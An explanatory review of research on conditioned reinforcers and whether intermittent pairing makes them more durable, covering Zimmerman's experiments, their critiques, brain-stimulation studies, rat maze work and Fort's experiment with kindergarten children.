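# Intermittent pairing and the durability of conditioned reinforcers

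## What is a conditioned reinforcer, and what does it mean for one to last?

A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behavior before it more likely to happen again. Food for a hungry animal and water for a thirsty one are primary reinforcers, which work without any earlier training. A conditioned reinforcer is a stimulus that has come to have the same effect because it has accompanied a primary reinforcer. For example, a buzzer sounds in a thirsty rat's cage, and a drop of water arrives a moment later. After a few hundred of these pairings, the rat may press a lever that does nothing except sound the buzzer. Papers from the 1950s and 1960s usually call conditioned reinforcers "secondary reinforcers."

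Both definitions depend on what the stimulus does. Water reinforces only an animal that wants it, which is why Fort (1962), in *Discrimination learning by preschool-aged children based on secondary reinforcement*, defined a primary reinforcer relative to a particular subject in a particular situation. Fort also called a stimulus only a "potential" secondary reinforcer until a test shows that it has acquired reward value, however often it has come with food. This caution is sensible because pairing a stimulus with a reward may not be enough. Egger and Miller argued in 1962 that the information a stimulus carries matters more, as Gonzalez (2021) recounts in *Elements of a compound elicit little conditioned reinforcement*. If a light always comes on before the buzzer and already signals the water, the buzzer adds no information and may gain little power to reinforce, even though it sounds closer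 in time to the water.

In an early demonstration from 1937, described by Fort, Cowles trained hungry chimpanzees to exchange tokens for food and then gave them tokens for correct choices on new tasks. The tokens worked as rewards, while tokens that had never been paired with food did not. Results like this made conditioned reinforcers attractive to theorists who wanted to explain how animals and people learn things whose ultimate reward is remote. A token that can still be exchanged for food can go on working indefinitely, but it is harder to say what happens to a stimulus after the food has stopped for good. If the stimulus loses its power within minutes, it can explain very little behavior that takes place far from any primary reward.

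### Testing a stimulus without the reward

To test whether the buzzer itself is a reinforcer, an experimenter has to take the water away. Otherwise, every press could be for the water. Researchers usually run this test in one of three ways.

One test is to see whether the rat will learn a new response for the buzzer. After training, the rat is given two levers it has never seen before. Pressing one sounds the buzzer, pressing the other does nothing, and neither brings water. The second lever is a control. Rats press levers anyway, out of restlessness or curiosity, so only the extra presses on the buzzer lever count as evidence. *The amygdala*, a 2013 review, lists this procedure in its glossary as "acquisition of a new instrumental response". The method is still in regular use. In *Environmental enrichment promotes adaptive responding during tests of behavioral regulation* (2024), rats had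 five daily sessions in which a lit lever appeared 25 times for eight seconds, each time followed immediately by a food pellet. A day later, the experimenters removed the food cup and gave the rats two holes to poke with their snouts, only one of them active, to see whether the rats would work for the lever alone.

Researchers can dispute how new the response is. *Function matters*, a 2018 review of research on clicker training (trainers sound a clicker just before giving an animal a treat), found only one study that had used the clicker to teach a new behavior. In that study, animals that had learned to press a lever then had to press a flap, which is nearly the same movement. They could have pressed the flap out of habit, even if the click reinforced nothing.

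Another way to test for conditioned reinforcement is to let the animal choose between two stimuli. In *Preconditioned cues have no value* (2017), one lever produced two seconds of a cue that had come before a reward, and the other produced a cue that had not. The rats pressed more for the cue that had come before the reward. In an earlier session, the same rats had pressed little, and without preference, for two cues that had never directly preceded a reward. Older experiments often used a maze in which one arm led to the box where the rat used to find food and the other led to a different box, with both boxes now empty. An advantage of choice tests is that general restlessness should raise responding on both sides about equally. But they measure preference only relative to the other stimulus. If that stimulus is unfamiliar, its novelty may attract the animal or put it off, and the result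 will reflect novelty as much as the old reward.

The remaining method keeps the old response and removes only the water. Suppose rats have been pressing a lever for the buzzer and the water together. The water then stops, but for some rats each press still sounds the buzzer, while for others it does nothing. If the rats that still hear the buzzer keep pressing longer, the buzzer seems to be sustaining their pressing. A well-known objection is that a test with the buzzer also resembles training more than a silent test does, so rats in the silent test have more reason to behave as though the situation has changed. The resulting loss of responding, called generalization decrement, could produce the whole difference between the groups even if the buzzer rewarded nothing. Testing a new response largely avoids this objection because the rat has no history with the new lever. Fort pointed out in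 1962 that experimenters had nonetheless relied heavily on the persistence of old responses, although theorists mostly invoked conditioned reinforcers to explain how new ones arise.

### Why the effect is usually brief

Each of these tests weakens the conditioned reinforcer it measures, because no water follows the buzzers the rat earns. The rat learns that the buzzer no longer leads to water, even though pressing the lever still reliably produces the buzzer. A strong conditioned reinforcer even speeds up its own decline, because it makes the rat press more often and so hear more unrewarded buzzers per minute.

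Fort found that responding fell within a ten-minute test in which kindergarten children could press a button for a colored light that had earlier come with candy. The group that pressed most at the start averaged about 29 presses in the first two minutes and about 18 in the last two. Some of the general decline was probably boredom, since presses on the comparison button also fell across the trained groups.

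Experimenters can slow this process by presenting the stimulus after only some responses. *The attribution of incentive salience to Pavlovian alcohol cues* (2015) tested rats with a lever whose appearance had previously signaled alcohol. The first three pokes into the active hole each brought the lever out for 2.5 seconds. After that, the number of pokes required varied unpredictably from one to three, partly to limit extinction within the half-hour session.

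A conditioned reinforcer's strength is different from its durability, so a strong one could be short-lived or a weak one persistent. Strength is how much the animal works for the buzzer when the test begins. Durability is how long the animal keeps working for the buzzer after the last drop of water, compared with how long it works for a stimulus never paired with water. Experimenters can measure durability in minutes, presses or unrewarded buzzers, and these measures may disagree.

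### The partial reinforcement extinction effect

A finding about ordinary responses suggested that conditioned reinforcers might be made more durable. The textbook chapter *Resistance to Extinction* defines extinction as both a procedure, in which the experimenter withholds the outcome, and its result, in which the behavior gradually returns to where it was before training. Resistance to extinction is how long that return takes. According to the chapter, nearly all theorists now regard extinction as further learning. Some of the original learning survives, since an extinguished response often returns after a rest and animals relearn it faster than they first learned it.

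In 1939 the psychologist Lloyd Humphreys reported an experiment on blinking. People saw a light, and a puff of air then struck the eye, until they began to blink at the light. For one group the puff followed every light. For another it followed only half of them, in random order. Both groups learned to blink at the light. When the puffs stopped altogether, the people who had received them only half the time kept blinking for longer. A puff of air is hardly a reward, but in this kind of conditioning "reinforcement" just means that the important event follows the signal. Experimenters soon found the same pattern in animals working for food. It is now known as the partial reinforcement extinction effect, or PREE, and Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell (2024), in *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, still credit it to Humphreys. ("Partial"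 and "intermittent" are synonyms here; the opposite is continuous reinforcement, on every occasion.)

The result looked paradoxical. As Hilton (1967), in *Partial Reinforcement of a Conditioned Emotional Response*, explains, the traditional view was that each reinforcement strengthens a response, each nonreinforcement weakens it, and resistance to extinction shows how strong the response has become. On that view fifty rewards mixed with fifty failures should leave a weaker habit than a hundred rewards, and the weaker habit should go first. Seitz and colleagues note that the effect is just as awkward for later models, among them the one that Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972. A simplified version shows the problem. Let V be the strength of the association, and after each trial let

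V ← V + a(r − V),

where r is 1 if the reward comes and 0 if it does not, and a is a small learning rate. With continuous reinforcement V climbs toward 1. With reinforcement on a random half of the trials it hovers around 0.5. In extinction r is always 0, so each trial multiplies V by (1 − a). With a = 0.1, ten unrewarded trials take the first association from 1 to about 0.35 and the second from 0.5 to about 0.17. The intermittently reinforced association starts lower and stays lower, so if responding followed V, Humphreys's groups should have come out the other way round.

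Other findings are consistent with his. *Resistance to Extinction* reports that extinction is faster after larger rewards and, in a number of studies, after more continuously rewarded trials. The amount of reward alone therefore cannot explain why behavior persists. The rival explanations mostly concern how easily a learner can tell that the rewards have ended, or what it has learned to do after a disappointment.

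Van Fleet (1963) quotes Jenkins and Stanley's standard 1950 formulation of the PREE, in which the effect holds when other things are equal and the experimenter measures behavior in single responses. The second condition matters when an animal has learned to make several responses for each reward. Hilton adds that the evidence is most convincing when the intermittent group responds less than the continuous group before the rewards stop and more afterwards. If the intermittent group was already responding more, its lead in extinction may not be due to the schedule.

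### What "intermittent" can mean

Applying this to the buzzer is less simple than it sounds, because experimenters have called three different arrangements intermittent.

In intermittent pairing, water follows the buzzer only some of the time. The pairing probability is the fraction of buzzes followed by water. If water follows 20 of 100 buzzes, the pairing probability is 20 percent, and the buzzer is an unreliable signal of water.

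In intermittent reward of the response, the rat presses a hundred times and gets water for twenty of those presses. The buzzer sounds only on those twenty, so every buzzer is paired with water, a pairing probability of 100 percent.

Intermittent delivery means that only some responses produce the signal during the test. For example, a rat may have to press ten times to hear the buzzer once, even though water may have followed every buzzer in training. This schedule does not show how reliably the signal was paired with the reward in training. The alcohol experiment described above used a milder version of intermittent delivery.

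Only intermittent pairing addresses whether an unreliable signal lasts longer. It is also called nondifferential training, because the stimulus appears on every trial, rewarded or not. Intermittent reward of the response is called differential training when the stimulus appears only on rewarded trials and the animal gets either no signal or a different one on the others. The arrangements compare as follows for a rat that presses a hundred times.

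| Training | Buzzers | Drinks | Presses that pay | Pairing probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Nondifferential | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| Differential | 20 | 20 | 20% | 100% |

The table shows why comparing nondifferential with continuous training is not enough: the two differ in the reliability of the buzzer, the reliability of the lever, and the number of drinks. If the nondifferential rats later press longer for the buzzer, they may have become used to pressing without getting a drink. That would be the familiar PREE, not evidence about conditioned reinforcers. Comparing nondifferential with differential training keeps the reliability of the lever and the number of drinks constant, although the rats still hear different numbers of buzzers.

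These distinctions are easy to miss in the literature. In a 1961 experiment that Fort describes, Armus and Garlich gave rats food for only 20 percent of their presses, but a sound and a flash of light accompanied every delivery and never occurred without food. This is differential training, so unreliable signaling cannot explain any advantage it gave the sound and light over continuous training. In the same year, Fox and King varied two of the arrangements separately. In training, food followed a buzzer on all trials or on a tenth of them, and in the test, the buzzer followed all, a tenth or none of the presses. Zimmerman, whose work in the 1950s started much of this research, had used rare pairing and rare delivery together.

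### From persistent responses to persistent signals

The hypothesis rests on an analogy. If intermittent reward makes a response persist after the rewards stop, intermittent pairing should make a conditioned reinforcer persist after the water stops. A rat that got water after only some buzzers should keep responding for the buzzer longer than a rat that got water after every one.

One reason for doubt is that the best evidence for the PREE in animals concerns things the animal does, such as running or pressing a lever. The buzzer and the water are events that happen to the animal, so pairing them is classical conditioning, like Pavlov's bell and food. Hilton found that the few researchers who had looked for a PREE in classical conditioning with animals had struggled to produce a reliable one. Wagner and colleagues gave one group of dogs food after every tone and another group food after half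 the tones. The dogs fed after every tone salivated more at the end of training and at the start of each day of extinction, and fell to the other group's level only as the day went on. Hilton did obtain the effect in rats, using a signal for electric shock. The signal continued to interrupt the rats' bar-pressing for longer if shock had followed it only intermittently, but this effect vanished when extra trials with shock came before the intermittent schedule. So intermittent pairing can make animals' responses to a signal more persistent, but much less dependably than intermittent reward does for actions such as lever-pressing.

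Kelleher and Gollub (1962), however, concluded in *A Review of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement* that a conditioned reinforcer is more effective the more often primary reinforcement occurs in its presence, which favors the reliable buzzer. Their conclusion and the analogy can both be true if the conclusion concerns strength and the analogy concerns durability. The rat might work harder for the reliable buzzer on the first day without water, but keep working longer for the unreliable one over the following week. The analogy fails if the reliable buzzer also lasts longer.

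## How did Zimmerman keep rats working for a stimulus that no longer brought food or water?

In a 1957 paper, *Durable Secondary Reinforcement*, Donald W. Zimmerman proposed a way to make conditioned reinforcers last. During training, the pairing was intermittent, and the primary reinforcer followed the stimulus less and less often. During the test, the stimulus was also delivered intermittently. Zimmerman tried the method with a buzzer and, two years later, in a runway experiment that attracted most of the criticism.

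### The buzzer experiment

In the 1957 experiment, which Fort describes, thirsty rats first learned to respond to a buzzer to get water. Zimmerman then gradually reduced how often water followed the buzzer, until it came only 10 percent of the time. The gradual reduction was probably important, because the rats might have stopped responding before training was over if the rate had dropped to 10 percent at once.

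Zimmerman put a bar in the cage only after this. Pressing it sounded the buzzer on a fixed-interval schedule. The first press after a set time had passed since the last buzzer sounded it again, and earlier presses did nothing. Water no longer followed the buzzer, but the rats pressed often and kept pressing, which Zimmerman took as a sign that the buzzer had become a strong conditioned reinforcer.

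Because the bar was new, pressing it was a new response that neither old habit nor generalization decrement can easily explain.

### Why make both the pairing and the delivery intermittent?

Since every unrewarded buzzer weakens a conditioned reinforcer, an experimenter who wants it to last can either make each unrewarded buzzer weaken it less or present fewer of them. Intermittent pairing is an attempt at the first. A rat that has always had water after the buzzer experiences something new the first time the water fails to come, while a rat that got water after only 10 percent of buzzers in training has already heard many without getting water.

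Intermittent delivery limits the number of unrewarded buzzers. If the interval were one minute, for example, a rat could hear no more than about 60 buzzers in an hour, whether it pressed five times a minute or fifty. When every press sounds the buzzer, a strong conditioned reinforcer makes the rat press faster, so the rat hears more unrewarded buzzers and the buzzer loses its effect sooner. A fixed-interval schedule largely prevents this.

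A simple calculation shows how the two can work together. Suppose a rat gives up once it has met a run of dry buzzers so long that, in training, a run of that length would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. If water follows each buzzer with probability p, independently of what happened before, the chance that n buzzers in a row will all be dry is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1, a single buzzer without water makes the rat give up. With p = 0.5 it takes five, and with p = 0.1 it takes 29. The rat trained at 10 percent will therefore make 29 presses before it stops if every press sounds the buzzer, and 290 if only every tenth press does. Real rats do not follow such a rule, and Zimmerman's schedule depended on time rather than a count of presses, but the example shows why two modest changes could together have a large effect.

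The example also shows a weakness in the experiment. Intermittent delivery multiplies the number of presses by ten there whatever the pairing probability was, so a long run of pressing does not show how much the rare pairing contributed. Fort describes only one training regime, in which all the rats went down to 10 percent. To separate the effects of rare pairing and rare delivery, an experimenter needs groups that differ in only one of them at a time. Fox and King later ran an experiment with such groups, and the effect was strongest when pairing and delivery were both rare.

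The sudden noise of the buzzer might also have excited the rats, and an excited rat may press whatever is in front of it, whether or not the noise was ever paired with water. A group that had heard the buzzer just as often but never got water after it would show how much pressing the noise alone produces.

Hallonquist (1970), in *The Establishment of Durable Resistance to Extinction*, gives a further reason for delivering the stimulus on a schedule. Food produces different patterns of responding under different schedules. On a fixed-interval schedule, for example, animals typically pause after each reward and then speed up as the next one comes due. If a buzzer delivered on the same schedule produces the same pattern, the animal is probably working for it much as it would for food. The pattern is better evidence than a count of presses, since general excitement would not be expected to rise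 and fall with the schedule.

### The runway experiment

In a more elaborate demonstration reported in 1959, Zimmerman joined a Skinner box, a small chamber in which an animal can press a bar, to a runway with a goal box at the end. During training, the rats ran from the starting box to the goal box and found food there on a variable-ratio schedule, meaning after an unpredictable number of runs. Zimmerman then stopped providing food. Pressing a bar in the starting box now only released the rat to run to an empty goal box.

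The rats pressed the bar for this release, and Zimmerman attributed the pressing to conditioned reinforcement. However, release into a runway, unlike a buzzer, lets the rat leave a small box, move about, and arrive somewhere else. Any of these might be rewarding even to a rat that had never found food in the apparatus. If so, release would itself be a primary reinforcer, and the rats would have been rewarded throughout the test, so conditioned reinforcement would not be needed to explain the pressing.

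### Was getting out of the box the reward?

In 1962 and 1963 the psychologists E. L. Wike and J. R. Platt, with colleagues, published experiments on Zimmerman's runway procedure. The first paper, *Reinforcement schedules and bar pressing* (Wike and Platt, 1962), varied whether the primary reinforcer came on every training run or only some, whether the conditioned reinforcer came continuously or intermittently, and whether a press produced a buzzer and access to the runway or access alone. None of these variables had a significant effect, alone or in combination.

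These results do not prove that schedules are irrelevant, since an experiment can miss a real difference. But if intermittent reward were the main source of the rats' persistence, the difference should have been obvious. The finding that the buzzer added nothing is easier to reconcile with Zimmerman's view, because the runway and goal box had also accompanied food. Access to them could itself have been a conditioned reinforcer, and the buzzer may have been superfluous.

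To find out whether the earlier food mattered, Wike, Platt and Knowles (1962), in *The reward value of getting out of a starting box*, tested four groups of rats that had never had it. Two groups could leave the box after pressing the bar, and they pressed as often as rats that had gone through the full training. The other two groups remained confined in the goal box after pressing, and they pressed significantly less.

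This was a much more serious problem for Zimmerman than the results on schedules. If untrained rats press as much as trained ones, there is no extra pressing for a conditioned reinforcer to explain. The confined rats' low rate also makes it unlikely that all the groups pressed simply because rats like pressing bars. The two high-pressing groups, like the trained rats and unlike the confined ones, had a chance to get out.

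Wike, Platt and Scott (1963), in *Drive and secondary reinforcement*, repeated the comparison and also varied the rats' drive (a bodily need such as hunger or thirst) during the test. If Zimmerman was right, a place associated with food should matter more to a hungry animal, and Hallonquist cites 1956 work by Miles in which the strength of a conditioned reinforcer did increase with drive at the time of the test. Rats under high drive pressed significantly more than satiated rats, but high drive raised pressing in the untrained rats too, and the untrained rats again did as well as the trained ones. Wike and colleagues rejected Zimmerman's interpretation.

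The researchers did not determine what makes getting out rewarding. One possible explanation was a desire to explore and handle things. If intense hunger or thirst interferes with exploration, as is usually assumed, satiated rats should have pressed more than deprived ones, but they pressed less. The researchers concluded that the experiment did not support this explanation, but they also questioned the assumption. Hungry rats may explore more because they are looking for food. The objection to Zimmerman does not depend on why getting out is rewarding, because it is based on the equal performance of trained and untrained rats.

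### A reply using two compartments

*Influence of Conditions at the Time of Reinforcement* (*Psychological Reports*, 1963) tested the idea of escape more directly. Rats learned to run for water through a guillotine door between two adjacent compartments. Later, pressing a bar gave them access to the compartment where the water had been, but the water was gone. Some groups had to make a different type of response during the test. For others, the experiment varied the relative sizes of the two compartments in both training and testing.

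Changing the sizes of the compartments is a sensible way to test whether rats simply want to leave a cramped place. If they do, entering a smaller compartment should be a poor reward. But entry to the starting box proved just as rewarding as release from it. The rats also learned in the test only if they had previously received water in one of the compartments. Requiring a different type of response did not reduce the effect, which makes it harder to attribute the learning to a movement carried over from training.

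These results conflict with those of Wike and his colleagues, whose untrained rats pressed readily. The apparatus may explain part of the difference. Release from a box into a runway could be rewarding by itself because it gives the rat room to run. Release through a door into the next compartment only moves the rat to another enclosure, and could have little value unless one of the two compartments had once held water. No single experiment compared trained and untrained rats in both settings, so this explanation remains a guess.

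Even if the guess is right, the reply only partly supports Zimmerman. It is good evidence that access to a place can acquire reward value from water given earlier. It does not show that intermittent reward made this value last, because the comparisons varied the compartments, the response and whether water had been given earlier, but not how often it was given. It also does not support the 1959 runway experiment. The appropriate control there is an untrained rat in the same kind of apparatus, and such rats twice matched the trained ones.

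The objection about escape does not apply to the 1957 buzzer experiment, because the buzzer did not let the rat out of anything. But the experiment supports a narrower claim than Zimmerman's theory. Rats kept pressing for a buzzer after training that combined rare pairing with rare delivery, and it remained unclear how much of the persistence came from the pairing and how much from the schedule during the test.

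Zimmerman later studied conditioned reinforcers without removing the water. In Zimmerman (1969), *Concurrent Schedules of Primary and Conditioned Reinforcement in Rats*, the rats responded on a fixed-interval schedule for water, and a three-second stimulus came before each delivery. Responses could then also produce the stimulus on a separate schedule, which ran alongside the one for water. This arrangement can keep a conditioned reinforcer effective by continuing to pair it with the primary one. It is useful for studying how the stimulus works, but not for measuring how long the stimulus would stay effective without the pairing.

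### Signals for brain stimulation

Other researchers tried to build durable conditioned reinforcers on a different primary reinforcer, electrical stimulation of the brain. Olds and Milner had reported in 1954 that rats would repeatedly stimulate themselves through electrodes in certain regions. The experimenter can deliver this stimulation at an exact moment, without waiting for the rat to find and swallow anything. Signaling it with a tone or a light also avoids the main difficulty of the runway, because the rat stays in one place.

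Stein showed in 1958 that the method could work. As Hallonquist recounts, Stein first measured how often rats pressed two levers, one of which sounded a tone. Stein then removed the levers and paired the tone 400 times with stimulation of the septal area, a region toward the front of the brain. When Stein put the levers back, the rats pressed the tone lever more often than before.

Knott and Clayton (1966), in *Durable secondary reinforcement using brain stimulation as the primary reinforcer*, compared continuous with intermittent pairing, which the buzzer experiment had not done. One group of rats received stimulation of the septal area after every tone, another received it after 50 percent of the tones, and a control group received none. According to Hallonquist's summary, both trained groups preferred the lever that sounded the tone, and the 50 percent group preferred it more strongly.

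This result supports intermittent pairing better than anything from the runway, because the groups differed in the pairing itself and no rat could escape from a box by pressing. The paper's title calls the reinforcement durable, but a greater preference could reflect the tone's strength as a reinforcer as easily as its durability.

Results were less encouraging with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, a deeper region involved in feeding. Rats press vigorously for stimulation there, but experimenters had failed to turn signals for it into conditioned reinforcers. The pressing also depended heavily on frequent reward. Hallonquist cites a 1955 study by Sidman and colleagues in which rats would not learn to make more than seven presses per stimulation, whereas food can maintain a hundred presses per reward. One theory held that each burst of stimulation both rewards the last press and creates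 a brief urge to press again, and that the animal quits early because this urge fades once the stimulation stops.

Hallonquist suspected that the usual procedure was to blame. When a rat gets stimulation immediately after pressing a lever, the press is more like swallowing food than working to obtain it. To separate the two, Hallonquist used a cage with a permanent lever and a retractable one, as Hawkins and Pliskoff had devised. Pressing the permanent lever brought out the retractable one, which delivered a fifth of a second of stimulation for each of five presses. It then withdrew, and the rat had to return to the permanent lever.

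In the first of two experiments, eight hungry rats learned this sequence with two signals, a noise and a flashing light. One signal, the cue, came on when the next press of the permanent lever would count, at intervals that varied around 30 seconds, and stayed on until the rat pressed. The second signal began immediately after that press, one second before the retractable lever appeared. The groups differed in which signal was the noise and which was the light. In the last stage of training, Hallonquist made the retractable lever appear after a random half of the presentations of the second signal, a pairing probability of 50 percent.

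The retractable lever then stopped appearing. Hallonquist ran ten daily half-hour sessions, alternating between sessions with both signals and sessions with neither, and compared the results with those from sessions held before training.

| Mean presses on the permanent lever | Before training | First two extinction sessions of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals present | 8.3 | 51.2 |
| Both signals absent | 17.6 | 26.9 |

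The signals clearly made the rats press more, and this effect lasted even as responding declined over the following sessions. The share of presses that came within 15 seconds of the cue also rose, from about 5.5 percent before training to 37.1 percent early in extinction.

It is less clear that the signals were reinforcing the presses. The cue came before the press rather than after it, and signaled when to press. Presses rose just after the cue, as one would expect if the rats had learned in training to press when it came on. Generalization decrement in the silent sessions could also have contributed to the difference. The signals had a larger effect in the group whose cue was the noise, and since pressing turned the cue off, Hallonquist suggested that those rats may have been pressing partly to silence an unpleasant noise.

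In a second experiment, four rats received no cue, only the signal that followed a successful press. This was closer to a test of conditioned reinforcement, and the effect largely disappeared. With the signal present, the rats averaged 26.9 presses at the start of extinction, compared with 17.3 before training, but the difference was not statistically significant. The signal also made no significant difference across the extinction sessions.

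Hallonquist cautioned that the second experiment had few rats and few pairings, about 400 per rat compared with about 1,000 in the first, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The signal may also have needed more pairings because it carried less information than the cue, in line with Egger and Miller's argument. But even a clear success would not have tested Zimmerman's central claim, because every rat in both experiments ended its training at 50 percent and there was no comparison group trained at 100 percent.

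## Do animals and children trained with rarer reward work longer for the signal?

Unlike Zimmerman and Hallonquist, other researchers trained separate groups on different schedules and then compared them in a test without food. Fort reviewed the experiments of this kind with rats before running a more elaborate one with kindergarten children. In most of the rat experiments, the groups that had received food less often in training preferred the signal more strongly. But this happened whether or not the signal was reliable, so unreliability may not be the cause.

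### Rats and unreliable signals

In 1958, D'Amato, Lachman and Kivy trained two groups of hungry rats to run to a goal box. One group found food there on every run and the other on half of its runs. The box was the signal, and it was unreliable for the second group because those rats ended up in the same box whether or not it held food. The researchers then ran 30 trials in a T-shaped maze, with the old goal box at the end of one arm, an unfamiliar box at the other, and no food in either. In the last 15 trials, the rats trained at 50 percent chose the old box more often than the rats trained at 100 percent. Boyle replicated the result in a U-shaped maze in 1961.

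The timing of the difference suggests that intermittent pairing affected durability more than strength. By the sixteenth trial, a rat could have entered the old box 15 times and found it empty each time. Only the rats trained at 50 percent were used to finding it empty. If the box had been a stronger reinforcer for those rats, their preference should have been just as clear at the beginning. The choice of arms also limits the influence of the ordinary PREE, since the rats have to run whichever arm they choose.

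Two schedules cannot show whether the effect grows steadily as food becomes rarer. In a doctoral thesis, *Partial primary reinforcement as a parameter of secondary reinforcement*, which Boston University put online in 2014, Klein wrote that there seemed to be little systematic knowledge about partial reinforcement, despite its importance in many learning situations. In an experiment published in 1959, Klein trained six groups of rats, which found food in a goal box on 100, 90, 80, 60, 40 or 20 percent of their runs. In a 20-trial T-maze test, the groups trained at the lower percentages most strongly preferred the old box over a new one. A peculiarity of one group is less likely to produce a pattern across six schedules than a difference between two.

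Fox and King, who used a buzzer and a bar instead of boxes, found the strongest effect when 10 percent delivery followed 10 percent pairing. This supports Zimmerman's combination of rare pairing and rare delivery, but it does not show whether rare pairing helps when every press sounds the buzzer. Wike and Platt used Zimmerman's runway and found no significant effect of either pairing or delivery, although getting out of the starting box may have been rewarding enough to hide an effect.

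The oldest of these experiments, from 1949, was also less favorable to unreliable signals. Saltzman trained rats to run down a straight alley to a distinctive goal box. One group found food there on every run and another on about 60 percent of its runs. Both groups later chose the arm of a U-shaped maze that led to this box more often than chance, but a third group, for which the box was a reliable signal, did significantly better than either. Saltzman's test lasted only 15 trials. In the experiment by D'Amato and colleagues, the advantage of intermittent pairing appeared after that point, so Saltzman may have stopped too early to see it.

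### Rats and reliable signals

Saltzman's third group also found food on about 60 percent of its runs, but the other runs ended in a different-looking box that was always empty. The box with food was therefore a reliable signal, even though many runs earned nothing. McGuigan and Crockett used similar training in 1958 and compared it with food on every run. Their rats trained this way, too, preferred the box that had held food more strongly than the rats fed on every run did.

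A rat that has learned that one box is always empty may choose the other partly to avoid the empty one. Saltzman's differential group had this extra reason to choose correctly because it was tested with a box that had always held food and one that never had. The groups without differential training had not learned that the second box was always empty. The reliable signal's advantage could therefore come as much from the low value of the alternative as from the high value of the signal.

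Armus and Garlich avoided this problem because nothing happened after their rats' unrewarded presses. In the test, one lever produced the sound and flash of light that had come before food, and another produced nothing. The rats that had received food for 20 percent of their presses chose the first lever more often than rats that had received it for every press, although food had always followed the signal for both groups.

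Egger and Miller's idea about information offers one explanation. If every press brings food, the rat can predict food from the press alone, and the sound adds no information. If only a fifth of presses bring food, the rat can use a sound that accompanies only those presses to identify which ones have produced food. On this account, differential training should produce a better conditioned reinforcer than continuous training, as Armus and Garlich found. It should also do better than nondifferential training, in which the signal again adds no information. Saltzman's results fit both predictions. But the account does not explain why the unreliable box did better than the continuously paired one in the experiments of D'Amato and colleagues, Boyle and Klein, since the rat could learn nothing from either box that it had not already learned from the run.

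The table lists the experiments with rats. "Unreliable" and "reliable" describe the signal for the groups that got food only some of the time.

| Experiment | Signal | Training schedules | Test without food | Strongest preference or effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saltzman, 1949 | Both kinds | Food on every run or about 60% | 15 trials in a U-maze | Reliable signal at about 60% |
| D'Amato and colleagues, 1958 | Unreliable | 50% or 100% | 30 trials in a T-maze | 50%, in the last 15 trials |
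| McGuigan and Crockett, 1958 | Reliable | Food on some runs or all | Preference for the food box | Food on some runs |
| Klein, 1959 | Unreliable | Six groups, from 20% to 100% | 20 trials in a T-maze | Lower percentages |
| Boyle, 1961 | Unreliable | As in D'Amato and colleagues | Choice in a U-maze | Intermittent food |
| Fox and King, 1961 | Unreliable | 10% or 100% | Bar that sounds a buzzer after 0%, 10% or 100% of presses | 10% in training and test |
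| Armus and Garlich, 1961 | Reliable | 20% or 100% | Two levers, one with the signal | 20% |

### An experiment with kindergarten children

Before Fort, only Saltzman had compared reliable and unreliable signals in the same experiment. Fort extended this comparison to two rates of reward, using 112 kindergarten children in Northampton, Massachusetts, averaging five years and eight months old. The children played with a box that had three buttons and three small windows that could light up red or green. During training, only the middle button and window were visible. When a press was rewarded, the window lit up for one second and then an M&M dropped into a tray. The training color was red for half the children in each group and green for the other half.

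Each child earned exactly 15 candies. In the continuous group, this took 15 presses. The other six groups received candy on 60 percent of 25 presses or 20 percent of 75 presses, with one of three arrangements for the light:

- In nondifferential training, the light came on after every press, with or without candy.
- In two-color differential training, the training light came on only before candy, and the other color came on after unrewarded presses.
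- In one-color differential training, the training light came on only before candy, and nothing happened after unrewarded presses.

Immediately after the last candy, Fort covered the middle button and exposed the top and bottom ones. One turned on the training light and the other turned on a light of the other color, but neither produced candy. The children could play for up to ten minutes. Those with two-color training had already seen the second light without candy, while it was new to everyone else.

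The table gives the average number of presses per child. Preference is the number of presses for the training light minus the number for the other light.

| Training | Presses in training | Training lights seen | Test presses, training light | Test presses, other light | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 15 | 15 | 49.1 | 83.4 | −34.37 |
| Nondifferential, 60% | 25 | 25 | 70.0 | 74.2 | −4.25 |
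| Nondifferential, 20% | 75 | 75 | 116.3 | 52.7 | +63.63 |
| Two-color differential, 60% | 25 | 15 | 116.3 | 53.5 | +62.81 |
| Two-color differential, 20% | 75 | 15 | 91.4 | 61.4 | +30.00 |
| One-color differential, 60% | 25 | 15 | 75.9 | 61.3 | +14.56 |
| One-color differential, 20% | 75 | 15 | 102.4 | 89.3 | +13.06 |

The nondifferential groups followed the pattern that Klein had found in rats. Children who had received candy after 20 percent of the lights strongly preferred the training light, while those who had received it after 60 percent showed no preference for it. But when the light was reliable, rarer reward roughly halved the preference after two-color training and made almost no difference after one-color training.

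None of these differences between groups was statistically significant. Together, the six intermittent groups preferred the training light by an average of about 30 presses, and chance would produce a preference that large less than 2.5 percent of the time. But Fort found no significant effect of the kind of training, the percentage of reward, or their combination on this preference.

The groups looked very different but did not differ significantly because the children varied so much. Some pressed as few as five times and others 250 times or more. Fort's analysis of variance implies that the standard deviation of the preference among children with the same training was about 118 presses. With 16 children in a group, the standard error of the group's average is 118/√16, or about 30 presses. The two nondifferential groups differed by about 68 presses, with a standard error of about 42. That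 is about 1.6 standard errors, and statistical significance normally requires about two. If the true difference is 68, an experiment would need nearly 50 children per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

The difference between intermittent reward of any kind and continuous reward is better supported. Fort analyzed the continuous group separately and found no significant preference for the new light. But that group averaged −34, compared with +30 for the other groups, a gap of about 2.6 standard errors. Leaving out the two-color groups, for whom the second light was not new, makes the comparison fairer and reduces the gap to 56 presses, or about 2.2 standard errors. These are rough calculations on a comparison chosen after the results were in, so they are suggestive at best. They also don't show an advantage for unreliable signals in particular, because the one-color groups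 contributed to the gap and their light was as reliable as the continuous group's.

### Did the unreliable light do better than the reliable one?

Saltzman had concluded that differential training was substantially better than nondifferential. Fort questioned this because Saltzman had compared them only at about 60 percent, where nondifferential training seems to be weak and differential training strong. Among the children, differential training was also better at 60 percent, but nondifferential training was better at 20 percent. This is a reasonable warning against generalizing from one percentage, although the children varied so much that neither result is secure.

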